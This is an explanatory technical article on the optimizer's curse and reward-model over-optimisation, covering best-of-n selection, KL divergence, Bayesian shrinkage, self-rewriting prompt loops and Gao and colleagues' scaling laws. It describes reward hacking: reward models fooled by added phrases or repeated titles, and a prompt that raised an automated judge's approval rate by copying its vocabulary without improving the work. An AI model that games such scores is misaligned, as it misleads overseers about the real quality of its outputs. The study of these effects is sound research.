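# The optimizer's curse and reward-model over-optimisation under Gaussian and heavy-tailed error

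## Reward models, best-of-n selection and the two quantities at issue

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the quality of another AI system's outputs, usually a language model's. Developers use one because judging qualities such as helpfulness or accuracy takes a person time and care, and a system in training produces far more answers than people can read. The score is only a proxy for quality, and a developer who selects outputs by score tends to pick ones whose scores are too high. With enough selection, the outputs can get worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. The optimizer's curse, a general result from decision analysis, predicts that when someone chooses the option with the highest noisy estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high. How much of over-optimisation this result explains depends on the distribution of errors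 in the scores, especially on how often very large errors occur.

### How comparisons become a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. They sent labellers pairs of summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They then took a language model that could already summarise, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict the labellers' choices. If the model gives summaries a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that a person prefers a is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the model to raise the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the labellers' choices.

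Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model of preference. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in score matter in this model. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary because adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

The scores go wrong for several reasons. People disagree with one another, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. The comparisons also cover only a small fraction of the texts a language model can write, and the network learns patterns that nobody intended. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries they had deliberately made worse. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, the smaller of two reward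 models scored a summary higher about two times in three when "What should I do?" was added to the end. The larger one mostly avoided that mistake, but in about 42% of cases it scored the post's title higher when it was written twice than when it was written once.

### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The developer draws n outputs from the language model for the same prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged and requires only extra computation for each answer.

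Reinforcement learning changes the language model. The model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, over and over. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximise the bare score r(y) of an output y. They maximised

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to y, π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the deduction. An output that the new model produces much more readily than the original did loses points. Averaged over the new model's outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models (defined below), so practitioners call the deduction a KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it: it discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the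 outputs close to the kind the reward model saw in its own training. The developers of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, added a similar penalty expressly to limit over-optimisation, as they explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It is still the most popular restraint of its kind as of 2026, according to Lambert.

### KL divergence, and its value for best-of-n

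The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an original Q, it is the sum, over all outputs y, of P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as P puts more weight on outputs that are rare under Q.

The standard formula for the divergence under best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, we replace each output's score by its rank q among everything the model might write, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. For a single random draw, q is uniformly distributed. For the highest of n draws, q has density n q^(n−1), which gives more weight to values near 1. The divergence is the average of log(n q^(n−1)) under that density. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log q, which is −1/n.

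For n = 100 the KL divergence is 4.6 − 0.99, or 3.6 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 5.9. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a way to interpret these values: accepting only outputs from a subset that has probability p under the original model produces a divergence of −log p nats. Best-of-100 therefore moves the distribution about as far as accepting only the top 2.7% of outputs would, and best-of-1,000 about as far as accepting the top 0.27%. The divergence grows slowly with n, and reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 draws.

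The derivation assumes that no two draws tie, but a language model may write the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general an upper bound on the true divergence. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when every output is so improbable that repeats among the n draws are unlikely, which is roughly true of long free-form answers but not of answers to yes-or-no questions.

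KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they advise against comparing the two by KL alone.

### Score, true quality and error

Write U for an output's proxy score, V for its true quality, and X for the error, so that

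U = V + X.

The equation holds without any assumptions because it defines X as whatever is left over. Statements about how X behaves are further assumptions. For example, Gao and colleagues take X to be independent of V as the simplest toy case. X can vary even if the reward model isn't random. A trained reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, but each output drawn from the language model has its own V and X.

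To measure V, Gao and colleagues used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, used problems with checkable answers, so V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Selection raises two separate questions about the output it returns. The first is how much the output's score, U, exceeds its true quality, V, on average. This is its overstatement, E[U − V]. The second is whether the output's true quality is higher or lower, on average, than that of the output a weaker selection would have returned. The following example uses five invented outputs whose errors average exactly zero.

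| Output | True quality V | Error X | Proxy score U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 9 | −2 | 7 |
| E | 3 | +5 | 8 |

Now draw n different outputs at random from the five, keep the one with the highest score, and average over every possible draw.

| n | Average score of the chosen output | Overstatement | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
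| 2 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

From n = 1 to n = 3, the overstatement rises from zero to 2.4 points, but true quality rises too. Someone who took the scores at face value would be disappointed but still better off for having selected. Over-optimisation occurs only past n = 3, where the score rises slowly to its maximum of 8, the overstatement doubles, and true quality falls below the 4.2 that a blind pick would have given.

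The overstatement can grow much larger without changing the true quality of the chosen output. If E's error rises from +5 to +50, the overstatement at n = 5 rises to 50, but the true-quality column stays the same because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, which has not changed. If E's error instead falls from +5 to +3, D wins at n = 5 and the true quality of the chosen output rises from 3 to 9. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the limiting case, in which the error is the same for every output. The gap between score and quality can then be arbitrarily large, and selection still works perfectly. Wahi also cites a production case in which a prompt change raised the rate at which an automated judge approved a system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the precision with which the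 system identified defects did not change.

The constant-error case shows again that the proxy's zero point is arbitrary. An overstatement of 2.4 is meaningful only if U and V share a scale, and training a reward model does not guarantee that. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by shifting every reward model so that the unoptimised language model's outputs averaged zero, and by rescaling the scores. A claim that V rose or fell is usually safer than a claim about the size of the overstatement, because it does not depend on the proxy's scale.

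### Estimate, then optimise

Reward modelling is an instance of a much older procedure, in which an analyst collects data, fits a model that estimates how good each option is, and picks the option with the best estimate. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, list uses such as targeting treatments at patients, offering discounts to customers and assigning refugees to cities. They note that the optimising step exploits errors in the estimates, because it favours options whose predicted quality exceeds their true quality.

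They built a simulated refugee-matching problem in which no assignment could beat a random one, then applied the standard method, which gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. V had not changed, so the whole estimated gain was overstatement. Bastani and colleagues attribute such results to systematic bias in fitted models as well as noise in the data, so the example involves more than the classic curse.

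*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the same sequence for language models, using human labels to train a reward model and then optimising against it. The human comparisons are the data, the proxy scores are the estimates, and the outputs are the options. The match is imperfect because the textbook problem involves a firm choosing among a handful of projects, each with its own study and independent error. A reward model scores every possible text with one fitted function, so similar texts tend to share errors. If it overrates long answers, drawing another hundred of them does not average the error away.

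### Tails, skew and why the upper end matters

The upper tail of an error distribution is the probability P(X > t) that the error X exceeds some level t, for large t. A tail is light if it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential e^(−λt) with λ > 0. Adult height is an example, since some people are much taller than average but nobody is three times as tall. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every such exponential, so very large values are rare but never negligible. City populations roughly follow this pattern, since most towns have a few thousand inhabitants and a few cities have tens of millions. Gui and colleagues list Gaussian, Laplace and logistic errors as light-tailed, and Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors as heavy-tailed.

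Skew is a lack of symmetry. A half-hour drive to work can take forty minutes longer than usual but never forty minutes less, so driving times have a right skew. When a reward model's errors have a right skew, the longer tail is on the side of overrating. Skew is different from tail weight. The waiting time for a random event that is equally likely at every moment has a right skew but a light tail, while Student-t errors are symmetric and have heavy tails.

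In practice, the two kinds of tail differ in how fast the largest of n draws grows with n. For Gaussian errors, it grows roughly as √(2 log n) standard deviations. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this rate for the top scores of correct and of incorrect answers. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises √(2 log n) from about 3.0 to 4.3. For a Pareto error with P(X > t) = 1/t², the typical largest value grows as √n, so the same increase in draws raises it from about 10 to about 100.

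A large positive error X moves an output towards the top of the ranking, where best-of-n selects, while a large negative error takes it out of contention. Output A in the table has an error of −4, nearly as large as E's +5, and never wins when n is 2 or more. If its error were −400, the rows for n ≥ 2 would be the same. Underrating A does some harm, because it is the second-best of the five outputs and selection passes it over, but underrating it further does no more harm once it has no chance of being selected. Overrating has no such limit, at least in its effect on the overstatement.

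As n grows, the result of best-of-n selection depends on a smaller fraction of the scores at the upper end. At n = 64, about 47% of the chosen outputs come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove a matching bound in the other direction: a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect on the result until n approaches 1/δ. A reward model that goes wrong only in its top 0.1% will therefore look sound at best-of-16, and the fault will begin to show at best-of-1,000.

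## The optimizer's curse and its size under Gaussian error

When decision analysts advise a firm on which of several projects to undertake, they estimate each project's value and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a firm that always follows such advice should expect its chosen projects to be worth less than estimated, on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. They define a project's true value as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A $50,000 study gives a noisy estimate of that figure, which might cost millions to work out exactly.

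Their theorem assumes that the estimates are conditionally unbiased. For options 1 to n with true values V₁, …, Vₙ and estimates U₁, …, Uₙ, this means

E[Uᵢ | V₁, …, Vₙ] = Vᵢ for every i.

If analysts could study the same projects repeatedly, each project's estimates would average out to its true value, whether the project was good or bad. This assumption allows the error distributions to have any shape, some estimates to be much noisier than others, and errors to be correlated across projects.

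### Why the winner disappoints

Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

U_a − V_a ≥ U_a − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b.

The first inequality holds because b is at least as good as a, and the second because a's estimate is at least as high as b's. b is the truly best option regardless of the estimates, so its error averages zero, and the right-hand side disappears when we average over the errors. The left-hand side averages to the overstatement, which therefore cannot be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the overstatement is zero only if the estimates always lead to the right choice.

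Keeping track of the gaps in the two inequalities gives a little more:

overstatement = E[V_b − V_a] + E[U_a − U_b].

The first term is the value lost by missing the best option, and the second is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds the best option's estimate. Neither can be negative, so the loss from choosing wrongly is never larger than the overstatement. This loss is relative to a perfect choice, so the theorem does not imply that the chosen option is worse than a random one or the one a less thorough search would have found.

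Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, also describes the problem as an over-optimistic forecast rather than a bad decision. In Gelman's version, a decision-maker faces many separate situations, picks the better-looking of two options in each, and averages the winning estimates to value the whole plan. This average is too high, and adding more situations does not help because each one contributes its own upward bias. Similarly, when a developer runs best-of-n on thousands of prompts, averaging over the prompts reduces random variation but does not remove the overstatement.

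Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse, but they took the idea of "postdecision surprise", the difference between the value a decision-maker gets and the estimated value, from Harrison and March's *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984). Gelman describes a 2007 paper with Rogard and Lu in which they independently reached much the same result.

### What makes the overstatement larger or smaller

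Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is the largest of three standard normal draws, which averages 0.85. The expected disappointment is therefore 85% of the estimates' standard deviation, whatever the units. The choice does no harm here because all three options are equally good.

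More options make the overstatement larger, at a diminishing rate. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two equal options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Write k(n) for the average of the largest of n standard normal draws. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general integral for the average of any ranked draw, which for the largest becomes

k(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx,

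where φ is the standard normal density, Φ is its cumulative distribution, and the integral runs over all x. A computer can evaluate it for any n.

Differences in true value make the overstatement smaller, because a lucky error is less likely to decide the choice. To show this, Smith and Winkler gave the three options true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ. A mistake in their simulation made the published disappointments too small. Tim Nieman, a consultant, noticed it, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gave new figures.

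| Separation Δ | Disappointment as published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The paper was right about the direction of the effect, but the curse fades much more slowly than it suggested. At Δ = 1 the corrected overstatement is still more than half a standard deviation, even though the decision-maker picks the best option nearly three-quarters of the time. The old figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim (2019) reprints them in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

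The size of the optimizer's curse also depends on how the errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each of which the analyst overrates or underrates by a fixed amount d with equal probability. The analyst chooses the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's value is overstated by d/2 on average. If the errors always go the same way, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overstatement is zero. If the errors always go opposite ways, the analyst always chooses the overrated option, and the overstatement is d. Smith and Winkler expect positive correlation in practice, because studies of related projects share inputs. Competing plans for one oil field, for example, might all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is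 there.

For equally good options with Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ and correlation ρ between every pair, the overstatement is k(n)σ√(1 − ρ). Only the unshared part of the errors affects which option is chosen, and the shared part averages to zero. If a reward model overrates only the long answers, the shared error does not change the ranking among those answers, but it still raises their scores relative to the short ones.

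### The Gaussian case when true quality varies

Best-of-n selection is closer to a different version of the problem, in which the options are random draws that differ in true quality. Suppose that each output's true quality V is Gaussian with mean zero, that its error X is Gaussian with mean zero and independent of V, and that the n outputs are independent of one another. The score U = V + X is then Gaussian with variance Var V + Var X. The highest of n scores therefore averages

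k(n) × √(Var V + Var X).

How much of that is true quality? When V and U are jointly Gaussian, the average of V among outputs with score u is a straight line in u, with slope Cov(V, U) / Var U. Since X is independent of V, the covariance is just Var V. So

E[V | U = u] = h u, where h = Var V / (Var V + Var X).

Best-of-n selects by score alone, so once we know an output's score, learning that it won gives us no further information about its true quality. The line therefore applies to the winner too. On average, a share h of the winning score is true quality and the remaining 1 − h is overstatement.

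If both variances are 1, then h is one half and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41.

| n | k(n) | Average winning score | Average true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

At n = 100, someone who took the winning score of 3.55 at face value would expect twice the quality they got. Selecting on the noisy scores was still worthwhile, because it achieved 71% of the possible gain over a random output. A random output has an average quality of zero, and a perfect judge choosing among the same 100 outputs would have reached 2.51.

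The overstatement and true quality both grow with n, and their ratio stays the same. Under these assumptions over-optimisation cannot occur, however noisy the scores are. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, h is 0.1, and best-of-100 returns an average score of 7.93 and an average true quality of 0.79. Going to best-of-1,000 raises the score by 2.3 points and true quality by 0.23, a small gain for ten times the computation. With other error distributions, the share of the score that is true quality generally changes as the score rises, and over-optimisation can occur.

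### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value rather than as the value itself. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, meaning a view of how true values vary before any study, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimate. The result is a posterior mean, and the analyst ranks the options by that. In the Gaussian case with prior mean m, it is

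m + h(U − m),

so the estimate moves towards m, and it moves further when the errors are larger. With m = 0 this is the line from the last derivation. The winning score of 3.55 at n = 100 shrinks to 1.77, which is what the chosen output is actually worth on average.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that ranking by posterior means removes the expected disappointment in general. The estimates determine which option is chosen, and the average true value of that option given the estimates is by definition its posterior mean. Posterior means are therefore calibrated, whereas the optimizer's curse theorem is about estimates that are conditionally unbiased. With h = 0.5 and m = 0, an output whose true quality is 2 gets a shrunken score of only 1 on average. But outputs with a shrunken score of 1 have an average true quality of 1, which is the property someone choosing by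 score needs.

The formula for h does not contain n, so the percentage correction is the same for the best of 1,000 as for the best of two. A larger search produces a higher winning score, so the same percentage removes more points. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, explain when this reasoning holds. They work at Meta, which tests product changes in randomised experiments and launches those that appear to succeed. The posterior needs no extra adjustment for selection from a collection of different changes, but it does need one if a team tests one change many times and keeps only the successful tests.

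When every estimate is equally noisy, h is the same for all options, so shrinkage preserves their order. It improves the forecast without changing which option is chosen.

When some options are measured with more noise than others, shrinkage can change which one is chosen. Suppose ten options have an error standard deviation of 0.5, another ten have 2, and true values in both groups have mean zero and variance 1. The best-looking option in the precise group scores 1.72 on average and has an average true value of 1.38. The best-looking option in the noisy group scores 3.44 on average, but its average true value is only 0.69. Choosing by raw score therefore usually means choosing from the noisy group. Shrinkage multiplies the precise scores by 0.8 and the noisy ones by 0.2, which usually moves the choice to the precise group. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that ranking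 by posterior means never lowers the average true value of the choice compared with ranking by raw score, and raises it if the two methods sometimes disagree, apart from exact ties.

### When the prior is wrong

All of this assumes that the prior matches how true values vary. Ben-Haim, who prefers non-probabilistic methods, asks of the probability density functions in the Bayesian remedy, "where do you get these pdf's?" The analyst observes only estimates, which mix true differences with errors.

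Suppose the true variances are both 1 but the analyst believes Var V is 4. The analyst then keeps 80% of each score instead of half. At n = 100 the forecast is 2.84 and the outcome is still 1.77, so more than half of the original overstatement remains. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* treats too wide a prior as the usual error, because people who know little tend to choose wide priors. A very wide prior hardly shrinks the raw estimates, so it gives a Bayesian justification for taking them at face value. A prior that is too narrow makes the forecast too pessimistic. Either mistake can change which option wins if the noise differs between options, but not if it is equal.

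In an earlier, shorter version of the Meta paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so under selection. In both versions, they respond by letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments. In the 2026 version, an experiment whose estimate is far from the prior mean gets a wider prior, and so less shrinkage. For example, with an error variance of 1, a prior mean of zero and a baseline prior variance of 1, ordinary shrinkage would cut an estimate of 2 by 1 and an estimate of 10 by 5. Their formula cuts the estimate of 2 by 0.89 and the estimate of 10 by only 0.38.

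This protects real breakthroughs from a prior that is too narrow. It also assumes that extreme estimates are mostly real. That is reasonable for large randomised experiments, because averaging over many users keeps the errors close to Gaussian. If the extreme estimates come from rare, very large errors, the method leaves the worst cases almost uncorrected. A prior therefore has to describe the tails of both true quality and error, which are the hardest parts to learn from data.

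Some corrections need no prior. An analyst who has two independent, unbiased estimates of each option can use one to choose and the other to forecast the chosen option's value. Selection does not bias the second estimate because it did not influence the choice, but the choice then uses only part of the data. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, avoid splitting the data by deriving an approximate formula for the bias and subtracting it. In a 40-asset portfolio problem with 100 observations, the uncorrected average underestimated the expected cost, while their correction tracked the true cost closely enough to find the best setting. Their formula requires a detailed mathematical description of both the objective and the decision rule.

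### A test on self-improving language models

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the Gaussian formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model is given its current instruction and some of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores each version on a small set of test questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting banking queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). To estimate true quality, Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 questions that were not used for selection.

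The theorem fits their setting better than it fits reward models, because accuracy on a fresh random set of questions is an unbiased estimate of accuracy in general, and the variance of its error is inversely proportional to the number of questions. A reward model's scores are not guaranteed to have either property.

The four rewrites share part of their error because they are all compared with the same current instruction on the same questions. As with the oil-field plans, the shared error does not affect which rewrite wins, and Hu and Tang leave it out when they calculate h. The formula derived above then gives an overstatement of (1 − h) × k(4) times the standard deviation of the measured gains without the shared error, where k(4) is 1.03.

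To check h, they repeatedly split the held-out questions in two, selected the best rewrite on one part and measured it on the other. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 questions, the Gaussian formula predicted the ratio of the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite to its measured advantage with an average error of 0.064. Using the actual distribution of true effects reduced the error to 0.034. The true effects were not Gaussian because an occasional rewrite was disastrous, and when that happened the Gaussian formula overstated the scores' reliability. With 16 questions, the winner's real advantage was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage.

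These predictions used information that a running loop would not have. In a harder test, Hu and Tang took 72 first-round changes that loops had accepted and predicted their overstatement from a prior estimated in earlier pilot runs. The prediction also accounted for loops accepting only rewrites that appear to be improvements. With 16 questions, the measured gain exceeded the held-out gain by 9.1 percentage points on average, against a prediction of 9.0. With 64 questions the figures were 3.2 and 3.8, and with 256 they were 0.1 and 1.3. Some predictions for single settings were much less accurate, such as 7.0 points on Banking77, where the actual figure was 12.9. Hu and Tang ran this analysis after seeing the data, and describe the result as agreement on average rather than calibration.

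The formula was less accurate in later rounds because the loops reused the same questions. With 16 questions, changes that replaced an already selected instruction were overstated by 5.2 points, while the formula predicted 9.7. Hu and Tang suggest that an instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, so the next rewrite has to beat that score. The overstatement still accumulated. In a pre-registered experiment, the final instruction's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

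On TREC, selection improved held-out accuracy by about 14 points in loops with only 16 questions and by 20 to 24 points in loops with 256. On Banking77, the reported gain in 16-question loops was 12.5 points, which was a large overstatement because held-out accuracy showed no measurable improvement (it changed by −0.6 points, within the margin of error). An earlier exploratory run had suggested that accuracy on Banking77 fell, but the pre-registered runs did not confirm this.

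Hu and Tang prove that true quality can fall under Gaussian error. Suppose every rewrite is worse than the current instruction by the same amount, and the loop draws fresh questions each round. Eventually a rewrite scores higher by chance and the loop accepts it, so accuracy drifts down even though every accepted change shows a measured gain. This is consistent with the earlier result, which assumed that all the options come from one population and have equally noisy scores. Here, one option is to change nothing, and its gain is exactly zero, with no error. A correct prior would shrink every rewrite's measured gain to its true negative value, and the loop would keep the current instruction. The case is plausible, since after the first round only 4 to 39% of rewrites in the exploratory runs were improvements.

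Hu and Tang tried to improve such a loop with Bayesian shrinkage, accepting a rewrite only if both its measured gain and its posterior mean were positive. With 16 questions, these loops finished 2.1 points below the ones that kept whichever instruction scored better, with a standard error of 1.1. The clearest loss was on GSM8K, where the prior came from a single pilot run. Fresh questions were a more dependable basis for the forecast. Scoring the first and the latest instruction on 64 questions the loop had never used removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still as large as many of the gains being measured.

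## How much of measured over-optimisation the curse explains

When true quality and error are independent and Gaussian, each increase in n should raise the proxy score and true quality in a fixed ratio. Gao and colleagues applied enough selection to test this prediction, in an experiment that later studies treat as the reference measurement. They found that true quality rose at first and then fell.

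### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, because the effects are small and a fitted curve needs many points. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT as their gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, held back 10,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. The output with the higher gold score was always labelled as the better one, however small the margin, so the data contained no annotator noise. A proxy's errors therefore came only from its size, its training and the limited number of comparisons.

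They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model's outputs against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. The gold scores follow smooth curves when averaged over many prompts, but are much less regular on single prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 draws was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a person.

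### The fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. With the original model's average gold score set to zero, the average gold score after optimisation is approximately

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. In the best-of-n law, α is the initial slope and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β), half of what the straight line αd would give there. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect the formula to hold for very small d.

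The best-of-n formula was chosen by experimenting with data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. Data up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, were collected only afterwards, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This successful prediction is good evidence for the formula, because a flexible curve fitted after the fact can match almost any data.

They did not find a formula that worked as well for the proxy scores. These looked roughly linear in d, but a straight line fitted poorly because the best-of-n scores curve slightly downwards. The formulas used for the gold scores, when fitted at low KL, predicted proxy scores that were too low at high KL. The study therefore has no tested law for how much the proxy overstates true quality, though it has one for true quality itself.

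Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more training data generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Replacing the language model with a 6-billion-parameter one reduced the gain from optimisation, but the gold score still peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. These results from two model sizes suggest that the overstatement depends much more on the reward model than on the model that writes the outputs.

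Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. With a penalty, the language model reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but its gold score did not measurably improve, so the overstatement grew. The penalty affected the gold score only by halting the model's movement earlier, much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement-learning experiments without a penalty.

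### What Gaussian error would have produced

In the Gaussian formula from the previous section, k(n), the average highest of n standard normal draws, is between 1.28 and 1.35 times d for every n from 2 to 60,000. Under Gaussian error, the proxy score and true quality should therefore both rise almost linearly with d, as in the best-of-n law with β = 0, and the slope for true quality should be h times the slope for the proxy score.

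A straight line in d is also about the best any method could achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if true quality is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no method with a KL budget of K can raise average quality by more than σ√(2K), which is 1.41σd. Best-of-n with a perfect judge gets within 10% of that limit. The Gaussian formula therefore accounts well for the αd part of the law but does not explain the −βd² part.

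Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They derive the Gaussian formula and show that it also holds approximately for errors of any shape if they are bounded and small. In both cases the gold score must rise with the proxy score. Since it fell, they infer that either the errors break these assumptions or something other than independent noise is involved.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

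Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their results using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of such failures. Regressional Goodhart, another name for the optimizer's curse, occurs when the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the score is a worse guide to quality. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length without limit, and selecting for high scores will eventually yield answers that are long but no better.

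They interpret regressional Goodhart as making α smaller than the slope of the proxy score, and extremal Goodhart as the main cause of β. The following table shows what this would imply for a proxy score of 2d, α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are invented values.

| n | d | Proxy score | True quality with noise only (αd) | True quality under the fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 2.37 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
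| 100 | 1.90 | 3.80 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 6.33 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

True quality peaks near n = 1,400 and then falls. Noise accounts for 81% of the overstatement of 1.46 at n = 10, and 61% of the overstatement of 5.16 at n = 60,000. So the curse could explain most of the overstatement at every n in the table without explaining any of the fall in true quality. The real percentages are unknown because they depend on the slope of the proxy score, which the study could not fit.

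Attributing β to extremal Goodhart is an interpretation that the experiment did not test separately. The main support is that β shrinks as the proxy reward model gets larger, which makes sense if larger models score unfamiliar outputs more accurately. But heavy-tailed errors would also break the Gaussian assumptions, and a falling gold score does not show which explanation is right.

Gao and colleagues consider a developer who uses reinforcement learning to cover the distance d in k equal stages, training a new reward model on fresh comparisons at each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k. Retraining would then reduce the damage from the β term but leave the regressional part unchanged. They did not run this experiment, and they expect the formula to fail if the stages are too short.

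### Unbiased scores and calibrated scores

A second difficulty with the overstatement is that Smith and Winkler's theorem is about conditionally unbiased estimates, while a reward model's scores may be closer to calibrated. Suppose an output's true quality is either 4 or 6, with equal probability, and each kind of score takes one of two values, also with equal probability.

| True quality | Conditionally unbiased score | Calibrated score |
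|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| 6 | 5 or 7 | 5 or 6 |

The unbiased scores average 4 for outputs worth 4, and 6 for outputs worth 6. However, every output that scores 7 is worth only 6, so the top score is always too high. Calibration moves each score halfway towards 5. Outputs with a calibrated score of 6 are worth 6, and those with a calibrated score of 5 are worth 5 on average. But outputs worth 4 now score 4.5 on average, and outputs worth 6 score 5.5.

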